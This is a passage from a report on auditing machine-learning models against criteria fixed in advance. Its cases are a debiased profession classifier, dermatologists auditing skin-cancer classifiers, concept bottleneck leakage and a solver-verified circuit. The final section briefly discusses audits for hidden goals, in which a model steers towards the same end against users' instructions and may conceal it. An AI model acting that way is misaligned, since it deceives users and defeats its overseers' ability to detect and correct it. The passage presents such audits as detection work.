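3. They set those 55 features to zero.
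4. In one version, they then retrained the final classifier on the same biased data.

For comparison, they trained another classifier that received only each biography's similarity to 20 words chosen beforehand, such as "hospital" and "tenure". They tested everything on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The middle column below shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, ideally 50%. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

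| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Limited to 20 chosen words | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Without the 55 rejected features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Without them, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without the 55 features that most affect gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

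Human judgement did at least as well as the method in the fifth row, which used gender labels to choose the features. With retraining, it came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers had decided to judge features by their relevance to the task before they examined the model's internals, and only the list of irrelevant features was drawn up after examining them. The balanced biographies gave them an independent check on their judgements.

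The experiment can't show how far judges would agree, because Marks and colleagues made the judgements themselves. They had also planted the gender problem, which made it easier to spot than a real one. There is some evidence that other people could at least understand the features. In a separate exercise, machine-learning researchers rated from 0 to 100 how interpretable various features were. The features most important to this classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for neurons.

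*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the procedure with more specialised autoencoders and, instead of using a human judge, automatically ranked features by how much each affected gender accuracy. This removes the differences between judges, but somebody has to name gender in advance and supply the labels.

### Two dermatologists and five classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-cancer classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained a second network to alter photographs of moles and similar growths until the verdict changed. This produced pairs of pictures of the same growth, one scored as benign and the other as malignant. The differences within a pair suggest what the classifier relies on. The method changes pictures rather than activations,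 but someone still has to describe and judge the differences.

Two dermatologists independently examined 192 pairs for each classifier, or 960 in all, without knowing which picture in a pair was which. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into standard terms, which the dermatologists could then pick from a menu, with a box for anything new. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist spent roughly 24 hours in total.

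The most common difference was darker pigmentation of the mole, which nearly always pushed the verdict towards melanoma, as it would for a doctor. The dermatologists also noticed pinker surrounding skin, hair, and brown spots away from the mole, but the effects of these features varied between classifiers. To check the effect of pinkness, the researchers recoloured 20,260 images. A pinker tint made one classifier's verdicts more benign and another's more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested.

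Differences between the two dermatologists typically didn't lead to conflicting conclusions about whether an attribute mattered or in which direction. They had helped choose the shared list of terms, which probably made agreement easier. It is also easier to agree on what changed than on whether a classifier should use it. DeGrave and colleagues consider reliance on lighting almost certainly undesirable, but they are less sure about other attributes. Brown spots may reflect sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma include them. Hair may indicate where on the body the mole is.

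Judging mechanisms afterwards doesn't avoid the ontology problem either. The dermatologists could record only what they noticed and had words for, and DeGrave and colleagues concede that this may have kept them from seeing patterns unique to AI.

### Why settle the criteria first

The brown spots also show the danger of waiting to decide which mechanisms are acceptable. Once an auditor knows that a classifier uses the spots, the auditor can justify allowing them as signs of sun exposure. Hair could be justified too, as could skin texture, which can reveal a patient's age. An auditor could find reasons to approve nearly everything that the dermatologists found except the lighting, and an auditor whose client is the developer has a motive to do so. The change from "all" proper nouns to "most" similarly moved the rule towards one that the model could pass.

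Scientists face a similar temptation to rescue a failing explanation by adding exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow the physicist David Deutsch in preferring explanations that are hard to vary. They give an explanation *E* the score

*hv*(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that *E* assigns to the data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. *E* is hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. As an invented example, take the explanation that a classifier uses only a mole's colour. If it gives the data a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and takes 50 bits to state, it scores −20 − 50 = −70. An exception for hair that raises the probability to 2⁻¹⁷ but takes another 10 bits brings the score down to −77, so it isn't worth adding. If the exception raised the probability to 2⁻⁵, the score would be −65, and the original explanation would have to give way.

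An auditor could use this score to reject a convenient explanation of what a model does, but the score doesn't determine whether the mechanism is acceptable. For example, the explanation "the classifier relies on rulers" might be very hard to vary and still describe a bad classifier.

Developers also need to know the requirements before they train a model. A company that knows from the start that its classifier mustn't rely on lighting can collect photographs taken in many kinds of light. If it learns this only when the classifier fails an audit, it has to retrain the classifier and start the audit again. Two companies assessed by different panels might also face different standards for the same product.

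### Models built around named concepts

Some developers try to build the acceptable mechanism into the model. A *concept bottleneck model* has two parts. The first, *g*, estimates a list of concepts that people have chosen, and the second, *f*, makes the decision from those estimates alone:

*c* = *g*(*x*), *y* = *f*(*c*)

For a photograph *x* of a mole, *c* might contain one score for a ragged border and another for multiple colours. A doctor who thinks the border score is wrong can correct it and see whether the decision changes. Such a model seems to satisfy even the strict clinical requirement by design, since *f* receives only clinical concepts.

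The weakness in this design is *leakage*, in which a concept's score contains information not covered by its label. For example, *g* might give a ragged border a score of 0.8 in an ordinary photograph and 0.9 when there is a ruler beside the mole. A doctor would read both scores as meaning that the border is ragged, but if *f* predicts melanoma only above 0.85, the ruler changes the prediction. Training the two parts together encourages leakage, because any information that improves the final answer reduces the training error.

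Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would block this route, but it would also discard real differences in how ragged a border is. *g* could still wrongly output 1 whenever it detects a ruler. Even ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, which could carry a lot of unlabelled information.

The 20-word classifier in the professor and nurse experiment resembles these models but is simpler, and its results look like leakage. None of the 20 words was about gender, but the classifier's answers still matched the person's gender 60.1% of the time. Similarity to the word "nurse" probably reflects something about women as well as nursing. The classifier with the fixed list was still much better than the original.

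In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) objects that a concept bottleneck provides only one readable checkpoint and usually works by simple matching in a narrow field. Yang proposes models with several checkpoints whose meanings people define beforehand. In a customer-service system, one checkpoint might be the size of a refund, which a person could inspect and correct before the system paid it.

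This is a proposal, not a working general-purpose model. Yang acknowledges that nobody can hand-write a vocabulary as broad as a language model's, which the Cyc project has been trying to do since the 1980s. The checkpoints might also leak information, because a neural network would still fill in their values.

### A circuit that a solver can check

Somani goes further and specifies the mechanism itself in advance, starting with a short program that defines which quotation mark should come next. Somani removes some rescaling steps from the language model because they complicate proofs, and replaces two attention heads with readable programs. Further training can adjust only how those programs feed into the rest of the model. One of the two programs turns out to be unnecessary. The final circuit's three connections run from the input tokens through one early component and one program to the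 choice of quotation mark.

A solver, which is software that proves or refutes logical statements, then checked four claims over a declared list of 1,280 prompts:

- The circuit always chooses the same mark as the reference program.
- Changing irrelevant content doesn't change the choice.
- Each connection is necessary for at least one prompt.
- No small change to the circuit's final activations alters the choice.

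The first three claims concern a finite list, so a computer could check most of this by running every prompt. The last one covers infinitely many possible changes and needs a proof. If the chosen mark *y* leads its rival *t* by a margin *m*, and no activation moves by more than ε, the choice is safe as long as

*m* > ε · ‖*u*ᵧ − *u*ₜ‖₁

Here *u*ᵧ and *u*ₜ are the weights that turn the activations into a score for each mark, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the sizes of the differences between them. With a margin of 0.6 and a total difference of 40, changes of up to 0.01 can reduce the margin by at most 0.4, so the choice stays the same. Changes would have to reach 0.6/40 = 0.015 to eliminate the margin. In the real circuit, the least secure prompt also had a limit of about 0.015. The solver verified all four claims, and the whole check took 67 seconds.

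These claims cover only a choice between two quotation marks on 1,280 listed prompts, and Somani reports an input outside the list that breaks the rule. They apply to the rebuilt model, not the one that came out of training. No such proof exists for brackets at this scale.

The model can also do the task without the circuit. When Somani removed both original attention heads, before installing any programs, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The same backup route remains in the rebuilt model. A hospital would face this problem on a larger scale. A proof that its triage model contains an approved clinical circuit would not rule out a second route that uses patients' insurance status.

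### Fixing some decisions and logging the rest

Somani's procedure may be more useful to auditors than the proof. Somani set the rules for selecting a circuit first, then tested each selected circuit once on prompts not used to select it. In the first round, the bracket circuit was right on all the prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Somani then added those new prompts to the development data and tested the next circuit on another new set, where it was right on 255 of 256. Mahale also set the main limits for the study of circuit explanations before seeing the results.

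An auditor could combine advance criteria with later discoveries in six steps:

1. Write down the concept, relation, test and threshold before opening the model, along with the cases they cover.
2. Set aside some cases, or a second model, that nobody will examine during the search.
3. Run the planned test and record the verdict.
4. Explore the model freely on the remaining cases. Log every new concept, exception or change of threshold, with its reason and its effect on the verdict.
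5. Test the logged additions once on the reserved cases.
6. Publish the original verdict next to the revised one.

The reserved cases protect against chance findings. If an auditor tries 20 irrelevant features with a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false lead is 64%, but it falls to about 5% if every feature also has to pass on independent cases. Testing a second model helps show whether the finding comes from the way the developer trains models or is specific to one network. If the second model doesn't use brown spots, the finding about the first still stands.

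Testing the classifier on new cases can confirm that it uses brown spots, but can't establish whether it should. To settle that, the auditor could ask dermatologists whether brown spots are legitimate evidence of melanoma before they learn what the classifier does or which answer would let it pass. The dermatologists would then have less opportunity to excuse a particular product.

A log lets readers spot excuses but doesn't prevent researchers from making them. Somani had planned to judge each replaced head individually, found that removing one of them changed nothing, and amended the criterion. Somani reports the change and argues that the unmodified model already had a backup route, which training shouldn't have to remove. Readers who don't accept the reason can still apply the original criterion.

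### How much of each requirement can come first

The three requirements differ in how much they leave for later:

| Requirement | Settle before the audit | Settle after looking |
|---|---|---|
| No protected attributes | The attributes, the meaning of "use", and the limits on association and influence | Which internal quantities are proxies, and whether each use is justified |
| Clinical criteria | The signs, the direction of each, and which of them the input can show | Whether an unlisted influence counts as clinical |
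| No hidden goals | A list of named goals, the test situations, and the success rate required on planted goals | What an unexpected goal is, and whether the model conceals it |

The ban on protected attributes is the easiest requirement to specify because the law names them. Nobody can list every proxy in advance, so Datta and colleagues have a human reviewer rule on each witness. But an employer can list the qualifications the job needs before the reviewer sees any witnesses. Inventing a justification is harder when the reviewer has to cite a qualification on that list.

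Textbooks supply most of the clinical criteria. The strict reading is difficult because it also requires a decision on everything else, and the dermatologists' study suggests that borderline cases are common. A hospital could decide in advance who rules on these cases and what evidence to require, such as a published link with melanoma that also holds among its own patients. It should also decide how to treat influences that nobody can classify. In the triage example, 35% of the influence matched no label, so this choice could determine the verdict.

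A developer can specify a search for hidden goals much better than it can specify the goals themselves. Before auditors examine a new model, the developer can set how many planted goals they must find and how many false alarms they may raise. It can also write down which behaviour would count as evidence of a goal rather than a bad habit, such as steering towards the same end in unrelated tasks against users' instructions. If the developer waits to define this until it has found odd behaviour and a launch date is approaching, it will have a strong incentive to dismiss it as a habit.
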